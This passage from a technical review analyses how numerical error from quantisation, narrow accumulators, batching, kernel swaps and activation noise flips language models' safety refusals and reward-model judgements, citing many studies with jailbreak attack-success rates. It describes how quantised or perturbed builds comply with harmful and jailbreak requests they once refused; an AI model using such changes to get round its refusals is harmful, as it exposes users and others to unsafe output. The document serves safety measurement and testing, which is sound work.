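where $\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|$ is the average size of the change in the margin, about $0.8s$ for normal noise. The half is there because only errors toward the boundary can cause a flip. Two models with the same numerical error can therefore have very different flip rates, because one has more decisions close to the boundary.

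Many services sample from the token probabilities instead of always taking the highest logit. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) extends the margin model to this case with a temperature $\tau$. With only two options and a margin $m$, the model complies with probability $1/(1+e^{m/\tau})$. At $\tau = 1$ and $m = 1$, that is 26.9 per cent before any numerical error, so sampling alone makes such a refusal unreliable. Averaging over zero-mean noise with $s = 0.2$ raises the probability only to about 27.1 per cent.

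### How a bias produces a shift

With zero-mean noise, a refusal with a margin of 0.1 and a compliant reply with a margin of −0.1 are equally likely to flip, so over many such prompts the changes cancel. Now add a constant bias $b$ to every margin. The probability that the model complies becomes

$$P(\text{comply}\mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+b}{s}\right)$$

With $b = -0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, the refusal flips 50 per cent of the time and the compliant reply only 16 per cent. The refusal with a margin of 1 still flips only about 3 times in a million.

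To see the effect on a rate, suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts per unit of margin on each side of zero, so 100 have margins between 0 and 0.1 and another 100 have margins between −0.1 and 0.

| Bias | Flips to complying | Flips to refusing | Net loss of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 217 | 17 | 200 |

A bias of −0.1 increases the total number of flips by only about an eighth, but most of the flips are then in the same direction. When margins are spread evenly near zero, the net shift is $\rho b$ and does not depend on $s$.

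Kaya found this kind of shift by adding the real 4-bit rounding error of two models to their original weights at half, full and double strength, and also with its sign reversed. Compliance changed almost in proportion to the error, whereas zero-mean noise would have had the same effect with either sign. Per unit of error, compliance rose 4.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B with prefilled openings and fell 7.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks. The estimated effects changed sign when the error did, although neither reversed build differed significantly from the original on its own. Up to a third of Llama's shift did not reverse.

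These were storage errors. Nobody seems to have measured the bias $b$ for an accumulator, and truncation does not have to produce a bias. If it lowers every logit by 0.5 per cent, logits of 20 for refusing and 19 for complying become 19.9 and 18.905, and the margin only falls from 1 to 0.995. A bias would appear if truncation consistently lowered one logit more than the other. This could happen if the refusing logit came from products mostly of one sign and the complying logit from products of both signs. Truncation in earlier layers could also move the hidden state along the refusal direction.

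### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A plain request for something harmful resembles the examples in safety tuning and should produce a large margin. A jailbreak disguises the request, which reduces the margin and sometimes makes it negative. A model can therefore refuse plain requests in every build and still change its answers to jailbreaks between builds.

Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45 per cent of Kaya's held-out jailbreaks in BF16. The next table gives compliance rates calculated by assuming that jailbreak margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that reproduces this figure. For plain requests, the assumed standard deviation is the same and the mean is 3.

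| Prompts | Original | With noise, $s = 0.2$ | With noise and $b = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| Jailbreaks | 45.0% | 45.1% | 49.0% |

The same bias lowers the refusal rate by four percentage points on jailbreaks and by less than a tenth of a point on plain requests. A test with a few hundred prompts would not detect the drop on plain requests. The noise alone flips the model's response to about 6 per cent of the jailbreaks, but to fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the plain requests.

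Even an unbiased error slightly raises compliance with plain requests, because the model initially refuses almost all of these prompts and there are few compliant answers for the error to turn into refusals. A small net shift toward compliance therefore does not prove that the error is biased.

When a refusal flips, the new reply will probably be a kind that the original model already gave occasionally, because an error near the boundary promotes the closest competing option. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* found the same pattern in agents that choose software tools, where only 0.18 per cent of the quantised models' failures were new and the rest repeated mistakes made at full precision.

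The spread of the margins matters as well as their average. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) suggests, as an intuition rather than a formal result, that a model whose safety depends on one critical layer will have similar margins for many prompts. Such a model would lose its refusals suddenly. If every margin is 1, raising $s$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increases every prompt's flip probability from 3 in 10 million to about 5 per cent.

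### Tests on reward models and judges

The most detailed test of this model, from November 2026, concerns preferences instead of refusals. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which give replies numerical scores. Developers use these scores to train chat models or to choose the best of several replies. The margin is the difference between the scores of two replies, and a flip occurs when quantisation changes which reply scores higher.

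Shewale and colleagues quantised eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with up to four 4-bit methods, for 30 combinations. They calculated $s$ as the standard deviation of the change in margin, without fitting it to the flips. Between 89 and 100 per cent of flips had an original margin below $2s$. This result is most informative for the larger models. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the NF4 format, only 7 per cent of comparisons had margins below $2s$, and these included every flip.

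They also tested three generative judges, which are ordinary chat models that compare two replies by answering "A" or "B". A judge's margin is the difference between the logits of those two tokens, averaged over both orders of the replies.

| Model | 4-bit method | Comparisons with margin below $2s$ | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.6B | NF4 | 24.9% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
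| Reward model, 0.6B | FP4 | 64.1% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| Reward model, 8B | NF4 | 7.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Judge, Mistral-7B | NF4 | 48.0% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | 22.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-3B | INT4, plain rounding | 89.9% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

The formula predicted too many flips for the reward models in all 30 combinations, and Shewale and colleagues do not explain why. This may partly be because the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so that most are smaller than $s$ suggests and a few are much larger. The residuals after a linear fit do have heavier tails. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution, whose tails are about as heavy as those of many of the residuals, the normal formula would predict about 13 per cent too many flips near the boundary. The actual overpredictions were typically larger, at 20 to 45 per cent of the predicted rate.

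The formula predicted too few flips for two of the six combinations of judge and method. The judges sometimes flipped at margins of three to five noise units, where normally distributed noise would cause almost no flips. This failure is more relevant to refusal than the formula's success with reward models, because a refusal margin, like a judge's margin, is a gap between token logits in a chat model. The formula could therefore badly underestimate how often refusals flip.

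The margin was a very good predictor of which comparisons would flip. For reward models, a randomly chosen comparison that flipped had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen stable one 92.7 per cent of the time. But the formula was a poor predictor of the total number of flips on new data of the same kind. Its average error was 2.35 percentage points, compared with 1 point for measuring the flip rate on 200 examples.

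Shewale and colleagues also found that many preferences can flip with almost no change in overall accuracy. Under NF4, a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B lost 60 correct preferences and gained 59, so its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points although 4 per cent of its preferences had changed. Other builds had a clear net loss, including one that lost 133 correct preferences and gained 71. As with plain requests, much of that imbalance arises because between 68 and 84 per cent of the comparisons with small margins were correct before quantisation, so more correct answers than incorrect ones could flip.

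Two other studies of quantised models support the link between small margins and flips. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two models that fill in several tokens at a time, with 4-bit weights and activations. Tokens with margins below 0.1 flipped 47 per cent of the time in one model and 51 per cent in the other, close to the half expected when zero-mean noise acts on near ties. The normal curve, with $s$ fitted to the flips, was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rates on average for one model and within 0.8 for the other.

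A large margin makes a flip less likely but does not rule it out. In one decision model tested in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the 16.3 per cent of questions with a top probability below 0.7 contained all the flips from one 8-bit build and 86 per cent of those from an NVFP4 build. But the NVFP4 build also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original model was at least 90 per cent confident, which corresponds to a margin of at least 2.2.

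### Shrinking margins

Wu and colleagues proposed a different account in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them* (2026). As Kaya describes it, they studied sixteen models and found that quantisation shrinks margins rather than adding random noise. The shrinkage is roughly linear, so a large margin loses more than a small one. A more general model covers this as well as bias and noise:

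$$\tilde m = c\,m + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde m$ is the new margin, and $c$ is below 1 if margins shrink. Shrinkage alone cannot flip a margin, because multiplying by a positive number preserves its sign, but it makes the remaining noise more likely to cause a flip. With $s = 0.2$, a margin of 0.5 flips 0.6 per cent of the time. If $c = 0.6$, the margin falls to 0.3 and the probability of a flip rises to 6.7 per cent.

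Some direct measurements support shrinkage. *HiFA4* (2026) compared BF16 and 4-bit attention on questions that both versions answered correctly, and found noticeably smaller margins in the 4-bit version, a loss that accuracy would not show. In Shewale and colleagues' smallest reward model, plain 4-bit rounding gave $c = 0.62$, while NF4 left the 8-billion-parameter model's margins at full size. However, adding $c$ and $b$ to the formula improved predictions on new comparisons in only 17 of their 30 cases.

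Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested Wu and colleagues' proposal on a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses between named options. They found that the margins were offset, as with $b$, but did not shrink. A linear fit still predicted the flip rate on new items after weight rounding, with an error of at most 1.1 percentage points. Whether margins shrink seems to depend on the model and the quantiser.

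Felicio's results do not rule out shrinkage. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered models, the margins of close decisions shrank about as often as they grew, with a median of 50.4 per cent reduced. But linear shrinkage hardly changes a margin that is already close to zero. With $c = 0.9$, a margin of 0.1 loses only 0.01, which random noise would easily hide. The results also do not rule out a bias toward complying or refusing, because Felicio measured the gap between the top two tokens in ordinary text.

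### When random noise is a poor substitute

Razan and Shivam came closest to testing the margin model on refusals, in a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, *A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization*. According to Kaya's account, they compared how real 4-bit error and isotropic weight noise (random noise with no preferred direction) affect first-token margins. As with the judges, the noise model predicted too few flips, but the refusals that flipped were the ones with the smallest margins at full precision.

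Random noise and rounding error of the same size can affect a model differently. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions. A 0.6-billion-parameter model was 3.4 percentage points less accurate with 4-bit rounding than with random noise of equal power, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model was 11.9 points more accurate with rounding. The smaller model's accuracy also differed by 5.2 points between two random draws of the noise, so a single draw is not a reliable baseline.

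Zero-mean noise in the weights can also shift the margins in one direction on average, because every prompt passes through the same altered weights, and the alteration may happen to favour refusing or complying. In Kaya's random controls for Llama-3.2-3B, three builds with Gaussian noise changed compliance with jailbreaks by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 percentage points, and three with shuffled copies of the real rounding error changed it by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0. The six changes average close to zero, but anyone using a single build would get that build's change, which ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

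## Refusal when the weights stay the same and the computation changes

Changing the accumulator changes only how the hardware adds, whereas rounding the weights or adding noise to them changes the model itself. A search of arXiv up to early December 2026 found no experiment that changes only the accumulator's width or rounding and counts refusals. Several studies keep the weights fixed while changing the order of addition, the kernel, the serving software or the precision of the activations, but only some count refusals.

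### A test labelled "accumulator dtype"

The closest match, judging by its description, is an experiment in Kadadekar's *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026). Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens for a larger model to check. Kadadekar ran three pairs of Llama and Qwen models through a set of safety tests in FP16, then again after switching what the paper calls the "accumulator dtype" to BF16. Refusal of plainly harmful requests fell from 79 to 78 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and stayed at 97 and 98 per cent for two Qwen2.5 models. Scores on jailbreak prompts changed by −0.8 to +2.7 percentage points.

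The switch probably changed much more than the accumulator. Kadadekar also describes the two settings as FP16 and BF16 "execution", and only 36 to 53 per cent of replies stayed identical, as one would expect if the weights and activations changed format too. The main runs used a laptop RTX 4080, an Nvidia Ada-generation GPU. The Ada chips that Khattak and Mikaitis tested add FP16 and BF16 products with the same 24 fractional bits, so the accumulator may be the one part that stayed the same.

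Kadadekar reports that all the changes were statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 3 points. That can't be right for the 2.7-point change, which would pass only if the standard error were below 0.2 points. The BF16 run produced about 4,000 replies per model across all the tests, too few for an error that small even in the best case. The paper estimates that a single comparison could reliably detect only changes of 7 to 8 points or more. The result rules out a collapse in refusal but not a shift of a few points.

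The same paper tests the effect of addition order more cleanly. With exact arithmetic and greedy decoding, speculative decoding would give the same text as running the large model alone. In FP16, 267 of 2,859 replies differed. Kadadekar attributes this to the order of addition, which can change because the large model checks several tokens in one pass. The safety label changed for ten of the 267, or 0.35 per cent of all replies.

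Changes can also be large on particular prompts even when the average change is small. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can refuse a prompt in BF16 and answer it in FP16, or the reverse.

### Batching and the order of addition

Most services process several users' requests together in a batch, which gives a kernel more rows to work on at once. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that this can change how the kernel combines partial sums, even though the weights, the number formats and the user's prompt stay the same. For a fixed batch, the result is usually repeatable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two common inference programs gave identical outputs from run to run on Nvidia GPUs, except where a kernel let parallel threads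 add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured the effect on refusal in four linked studies. The first covered 31,410 scored rows from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, where a row is one prompt whose replies are compared across two or more serving conditions. Changing the condition altered the label of 0.51 per cent of safety rows and 0.14 per cent of rows that tested knowledge or reasoning, so refusal looked unusually fragile.

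Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In the rest, the model had usually worded the same refusal differently, and the automatic scorer had misread one version. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 per cent. Seventeen flips in 31,410 rows would be 0.05 per cent, so the corrected rate presumably refers to a smaller set of rows. Only one person did the review, but it suggests that any flip rate based on phrase matching may be unreliable.

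The apparent fragility of refusal also disappeared when Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as other labels. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models, and the type of safety training did not predict a model's rate. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't flip if the text stays the same.

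The direction of the flips does not establish a bias in the arithmetic. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way. In a further study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went toward unsafe replies. Errors that average zero also produce more flips in one direction when more of the close decisions start on one side. The 31 flips also come from three conditions that probably share prompts, so a single fragile prompt could appear several times. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22 per cent of cases that requests had run together, and the study would have missed any overall change in the rate smaller than 4.7 points.

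The strongest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Kadadekar reran 55 rows whose scores had already flipped. The experiment used an H100 and vLLM, a widely used serving program, first in its normal mode and then with batch-invariant kernels, which process each request the same way regardless of what else is in the batch.

| Kernels | Rows | Changed texts | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
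| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

All 22 changed labels were on safety rows. An automatic scorer assigned the labels, so some of the changes may again be rephrased refusals, but scoring errors can't explain why every text became identical under batch-invariant kernels. On this hardware and software, the flips depended on how the kernels handled the batch. The standard kernels reproduced only 22 of the 55 original flips, and 15 of those went in the original direction. That makes sense if the margins are so small that a different chip or software version can change the outcome. Kadadekar chose the rows because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals flip in normal use.

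### Why batching does not test a narrower accumulator

Batching experiments compare two runs that use the same number formats and, normally, the same accumulator. Each run has its own rounding error, and the comparison shows only the difference between the two errors, not how far either run is from the exact answer.

Suppose the 13-bit truncating unit described earlier adds 4,096 positive products and loses about 8 per cent of the total. It would lose roughly 8 per cent again if the products were added in a different order. A batching test would detect the small difference between the two losses but miss nearly all of the error they share. That shared error is also the most likely to cause a bias, because truncation pulls the total toward zero in any order.

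The size of the error also matters. Kadadekar's models ran in FP16. The H100 keeps 25 fractional bits when it adds FP16 products, but only 13 when it adds FP8 products on its native FP8 unit. The 0.16 per cent flip rate in FP16 therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the rate in native FP8.

For the same reason, batch-invariant kernels make replies reproducible without making them accurate. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested both properties on 3,380 questions with gradable answers. It compared a reference run with a run that received the same requests in a different order, and with runs using seven serving features that should not alter the mathematics. With batch-invariant kernels, all of these runs reproduced the reference text on every question. Storing the attention cache in FP8 still changed whether the answer was correct on 3.91 per cent of questions. That error comes from storage, but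 a narrow accumulator could likewise give the same wrong sum for every batch.

### A kernel swap with exact sums

Changing the kernel can alter replies even when the accumulator makes no error. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in vLLM with 8-bit integer weights and activations. Chen swapped one multiplication kernel for another that does the same job and kept the model file, prompts, GPU and decoding method fixed. With the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart. Yet the two kernels' outputs differed somewhere in every reply, including all 64 in the largest test and all 16 with Qwen3-8B.

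The sums cannot be responsible, because Chen confirmed that none of the 32-bit integer totals could overflow. The difference arises afterwards, when the kernel converts the integer total $A$ into an ordinary number by multiplying it by a scale for the activations, $s_a$, and a scale for the weights, $s_w$. A kernel can compute either

$$(A \cdot s_a)\cdot s_w \qquad\text{or}\qquad A\cdot(s_a \cdot s_w)$$

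and the two round differently. The result then rounds to BF16, where a tiny difference sometimes tips it to the next value.

Chen checked this by feeding identical inputs to both kernels at every layer. Outputs differed in 188 of the smaller model's 196 layers, but only for about 5 numbers in a million, and never by more than one BF16 step. Chen then replaced every scale with a power of two, which adds no rounding error because multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent. All the differences disappeared. A similar change to the weight scales in the model file made whole replies identical too.

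Rewriting the scales in a finished model raised perplexity by 157 per cent, according to the follow-up paper, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026). Quantising the model again with power-of-two scales from the start kept the exact agreement at three model sizes and changed perplexity by less than half a per cent, so the explanation does not depend on the model being damaged.

These very small differences changed surprisingly many tokens. When both kernels processed the same text, so that earlier flips could not influence later ones, they chose different tokens at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7 per cent. By comparison, batching in FP16 flipped 0.19 per cent of choices in the small Qwen model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested. Chen also saw flips at much larger margins, up to about 9 logits, compared with 0.05 in the Qwen test.

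This may be partly because an 8-bit build rounds its activations again before every layer. If a difference of one BF16 step pushes an activation across a rounding boundary, it becomes a difference of one 8-bit step, which can be much larger. A build with 8-bit activations could then be more sensitive than a 16-bit build to any small error, including accumulation error. Chen did not test this explanation or measure refusals.

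A separate test in the same paper used FP8, where the sums are not exact. Chen gave two FP8 kernels the same random inputs on an RTX 4090 and counted the outputs that differed. With K = 512, 8.2 per cent did. With K = 32,768, 52.7 per cent did, and a growing share differed by more than one BF16 step. In a similar but not fully matched test with 8-bit integers, no more than 8 outputs per million differed at any length. Chen fitted the FP8 results with

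$$\text{share of outputs that differ} = 1 - e^{-cK^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.52$$

for a constant $c$. An exponent near one half fits the $\sqrt K$ growth of independent rounding errors.

The RTX 4090 is also an Ada chip, so its FP8 unit probably keeps only 13 fractional bits. Chen's comparison may be the clearest sign from serving kernels that low-precision accumulation makes results depend on the implementation. But the kernels might also promote their partial sums at different intervals, and the comparison used random matrices rather than a model's replies.

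### Restarts, engines and kernels compared with quantisation

These effects are easier to judge beside the effect of quantising the model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured both on the same 2,400 questions, using two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). The models do classification, choosing one answer from a fixed list, such as a customer's intent, and none of these decisions is a refusal.

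| What changed | Flips, 9B | Flips, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Serving program, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to 8-bit, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 to 8-bit, vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
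| BF16 to 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to 4-bit, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Changes that left the stored model the same, such as a different kernel, batch or program, flipped between 0 and 0.92 per cent of decisions. The 8-bit builds flipped 0.9 to 2.1 per cent and the 4-bit builds 3.5 to 5.8 per cent. In this test, 4-bit quantisation clearly flipped more decisions than changes to the computation alone. The 8-bit result is less clear, because Q8_0 caused barely more flips than restarting an NVFP4 server with identical settings.

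That restart figure varies depending on which starts are compared. A third start of the 27B model's NVFP4 build differed from the second on 4 decisions but from the first on 22. The cause is unknown, though the first start compiled the program from scratch and the later ones loaded a saved compiled version. Someone who compared one run of a quantised model with one run of the original would count these flips as quantisation error.

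On the 9B model, some of the changes caused by FP8 and by switching programs cancelled out. The FP8 build differed from BF16 on 51 decisions when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when BF16 ran in another program.

The table can't isolate accumulation error, because moving from BF16 to FP8 changes the stored weights, the activations and possibly the precision of the sum together. FP8 flipped more decisions than Q8_0 at the same nominal width, but the fact that E4M3 has only 4 bits of precision could alone account for this.

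Differences between serving programs can be much larger, but often for reasons unrelated to rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same FP16 models in five inference engines and a reference program. For one model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines.

This is one of the few measurements of safety with fixed weights, but the engines did not all run the same computation. For this model, Ollama and LMDeploy both added an extra start token to the prompt, and Ollama also penalised repeated words. Correcting the penalty alone raised the model's score on a mathematics test in Ollama by 11.67 points. Pape and colleagues traced these causes on mathematics and science questions but not on the jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9 points comes from arithmetic.

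They also found a case where the outcome changed without any difference in rounding. When two tokens have exactly equal FP16 logits, PyTorch always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's kernel picks the one whose thread finishes first. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule changed the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of 198 science questions by 3.5 points. A test of accumulators would need to keep the tie-breaking rule constant, or this effect could look like accumulation error.

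### Errors added to activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, found much larger effects on refusal. They kept the weights at 16 bits and disturbed the activations entering the two matrix multiplications of each feed-forward block. They then measured the attack success rate on 520 plainly harmful requests, and used perplexity on Wikipedia text to check that the model still worked.

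One set of experiments added zero-mean random noise to ten models and increased it until attack success peaked. Beyond that point, the models began to produce gibberish. The next table covers five of the models, with noise added before the first matrix of each block.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, peak | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
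| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 37.5% | 5.74 | 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.6% | 73.2% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.71 | 24.79 |

In the Llama-2, Qwen and Mistral models, refusal failed while perplexity hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the damage. Zhang and colleagues say the same of Llama-3.1-8B, but its perplexity nearly doubled at the peak. Phi-3-Mini's perplexity almost quadrupled.

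Plain requests should have large margins, so random errors in the margin alone can't explain such high rates. Zero-mean error can turn at most half of a set of refusals into compliance, and several models complied with far more than half of the requests. Fresh noise at every token may give each refusal several chances to fail, or the noise may push margins toward compliance on average, even though its own mean is zero.

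Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the activations favours the second explanation. In Llama-2-7B and Phi-3-Mini, the first layer's activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. With noise, the harmful group spread out and overlapped the harmless one, and the average similarity between harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40. If a model refuses only prompts it recognises as harmful, any disturbance that makes recognition less reliable will mostly lead it to comply.

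Noise in the first four to seven layers caused most of the damage, and noise only in later layers had little effect. Early errors pass through more of the network, and the model may need its early layers to recognise a harmful prompt. The noise also had the same absolute size in every layer, so it was relatively stronger in the early layers if activations are smaller there. If accumulation error behaves the same way, the precision of the first few layers may matter most for refusal.

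### How accumulation error compares

The paper gives enough detail to compare its errors with accumulation error, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Activations entering the first matrix of a feed-forward block had a standard deviation of about 0.35. An independent error of 0.035 in each activation is therefore about 10 per cent of a typical value, and it produces a relative error of about the same size in a typical dot product.

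One method that Zhang and colleagues tested reduces computation by setting the smallest activations to zero. The next table gives the sizes of the resulting errors, which follow from the normal distribution that the researchers fitted to the activations.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Error relative to a typical activation | Attack success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% | 8.05 |
| Smallest 10% set to zero | 2% | 5.0% | 8.05 |
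| Smallest 25% set to zero | 9% | 28.9% | 8.09 |
| 8-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 8% | 41.9% | 9.56 |
| 4-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 10% | 55.2% | 10.35 |
| Random noise at its most harmful | 21% | 69.2% | 14.79 |

For 4,096 products of mixed sign, a 13-bit truncating accumulator gives an error of about 0.2 per cent of a typical result. This is a tenth of the smallest error in the table and about a fortieth of the error from 8-bit activations. Promotion to FP32 every 128 products would reduce the error further, and an accumulator with 25 fractional bits would make it thousands of times smaller. On this estimate, even the H100's narrow FP8 accumulation should affect refusal much less than the disturbances that Zhang and colleagues tested.

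The estimate could be too low for some layers. When all the products have the same sign, the same accumulator loses about 8 per cent, as large as the 8-bit activation error. A few very large products would also make truncation coarser. Accumulation error also affects the attention layers, which Zhang and colleagues left undisturbed. Errors of equal size can have different effects. BumbleBee, a method that replaces parts of the computation with polynomials, produced almost the same error as 8-bit activations, but its attack success rate was 20.6 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for 8-bit activations.

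### Why 8-bit activations did so much damage

The 41.9 per cent rate for 8-bit activations is hard to reconcile with other work. Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted refusal by little more than one percentage point. The FP8 builds in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, which had 8-bit weights and activations, changed about 2 per cent of decisions. OmniQuant, a second 8-bit method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, also gave a high rate, 33.5 per cent, so the result isn't limited to SmoothQuant.

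A poor choice of scale is the most likely cause. Zhang and colleagues' example formula uses one scale for a whole tensor, the full array of activations, so a single extreme value makes the steps coarser for all the others. Their 8-bit error had a standard deviation of 0.027. Rounding to evenly spaced levels produces an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps, so the steps must have been about 0.094 apart. With 127 steps on each side of zero, the largest activation would be near 12, or 34 times the typical size. Giving each token its own scale, as Chen's 8-bit models do, would confine most of the extra error to the tokens with extreme values.

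The 4-bit results do not fit this account. Moving from 8 to 4 bits with the same range should make the steps, and therefore the error, about 17 times larger, but the reported error rose by only 30 per cent, from 0.027 to 0.035. Either the two settings differed in more than the number of bits, or the 8-bit version had some additional source of error. Perplexity also rose from 8.05 to 9.56 with 8-bit activations, a sign that this version was already noticeably worse.

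Errors by the judge could also have contributed to the 41.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing classifier on 120 more replies, labelled by hand and all from one puzzle-based jailbreak. It found almost nothing harmful in the original model's replies, so it does not generally mistake refusals for compliance, but it could still misjudge the less coherent replies of a damaged model. Rerunning the same 520 requests with a separate scale for each token, and having people check a sample of the replies, would show how much of the 41.9 per cent comes from using 8 bits and how much from this implementation.

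## Refusal after weights, activations or caches are quantised

A better choice of scale might have prevented much of the damage that Zhang and colleagues measured with 8-bit activations. Studies of 4-bit weights disagree even more widely. In one audit, ordinary quantisation lowers refusal by more than 50 percentage points, while in another most models resist harmful requests as well as before. Some of these studies change the software as well as the stored numbers, but a few help to separate the effects of the two changes.

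### Audits that found lost refusals

Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantised variants with a language-model judge that they checked against human labels. Quantisation could make models less safe, but no method was consistently the safest, so switching to another quantiser does not reliably avoid the problem.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported large safety losses for every method tested. The next table gives the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AWQ uses sample text to choose the rounded values but does not train the model further. The other three methods train it further, here on ten ordinary conversations.

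| Method | Original model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, with random sampling | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |

AWQ has a different baseline because Chen and colleagues tested it at a high sampling temperature, which had already raised the original model's rate to 29.8 per cent. Comparing AWQ's 42.4 per cent with 0.3 per cent would attribute the effect of the higher temperature to AWQ.

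For the other three methods, the extra training probably explains most of the rise. Steps are about 17 times coarser in a 4-bit format than in an 8-bit one, yet moving from 8 to 4 bits added less than two percentage points. Chen and colleagues note that slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal even at full precision. Their assessment does not include a 16-bit model trained on the same ten conversations, which would have shown how much of the rise was due to training. Attack success reached 85.3 per cent when they used ten harmful examples instead, but that is mainly evidence about training data. The assessment does not specify a kernel or accumulator.

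*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 builds of six models without extra training. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters. Most builds were in llama.cpp formats, whose names begin with the nominal number of bits. The rest used AWQ or GPTQ, another 4-bit method that relies on sample text. Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if refusal fell by at least 10 points while a measure of text quality fell by no more than 2.

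| Format | Builds | Largest change in judged refusal (points) | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

Almost all the reported changes are whole multiples of 1/220, so each rate was probably measured on 220 prompts. The largest change for Q4_K_M would then be six prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

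The changes in the last column come from a different scorer, which apparently searches for refusal phrases. By that measure, the worst build was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 68 points. The two scorers' refusal rates differed by 65 points for one Mistral-7B build, and the choice of scorer also affects which builds count as dangerous. The Q3_K_S build in the last column lost 13.6 points on the phrase score, but no Q3_K_S build changed by as much as 10 points on the judge's score.

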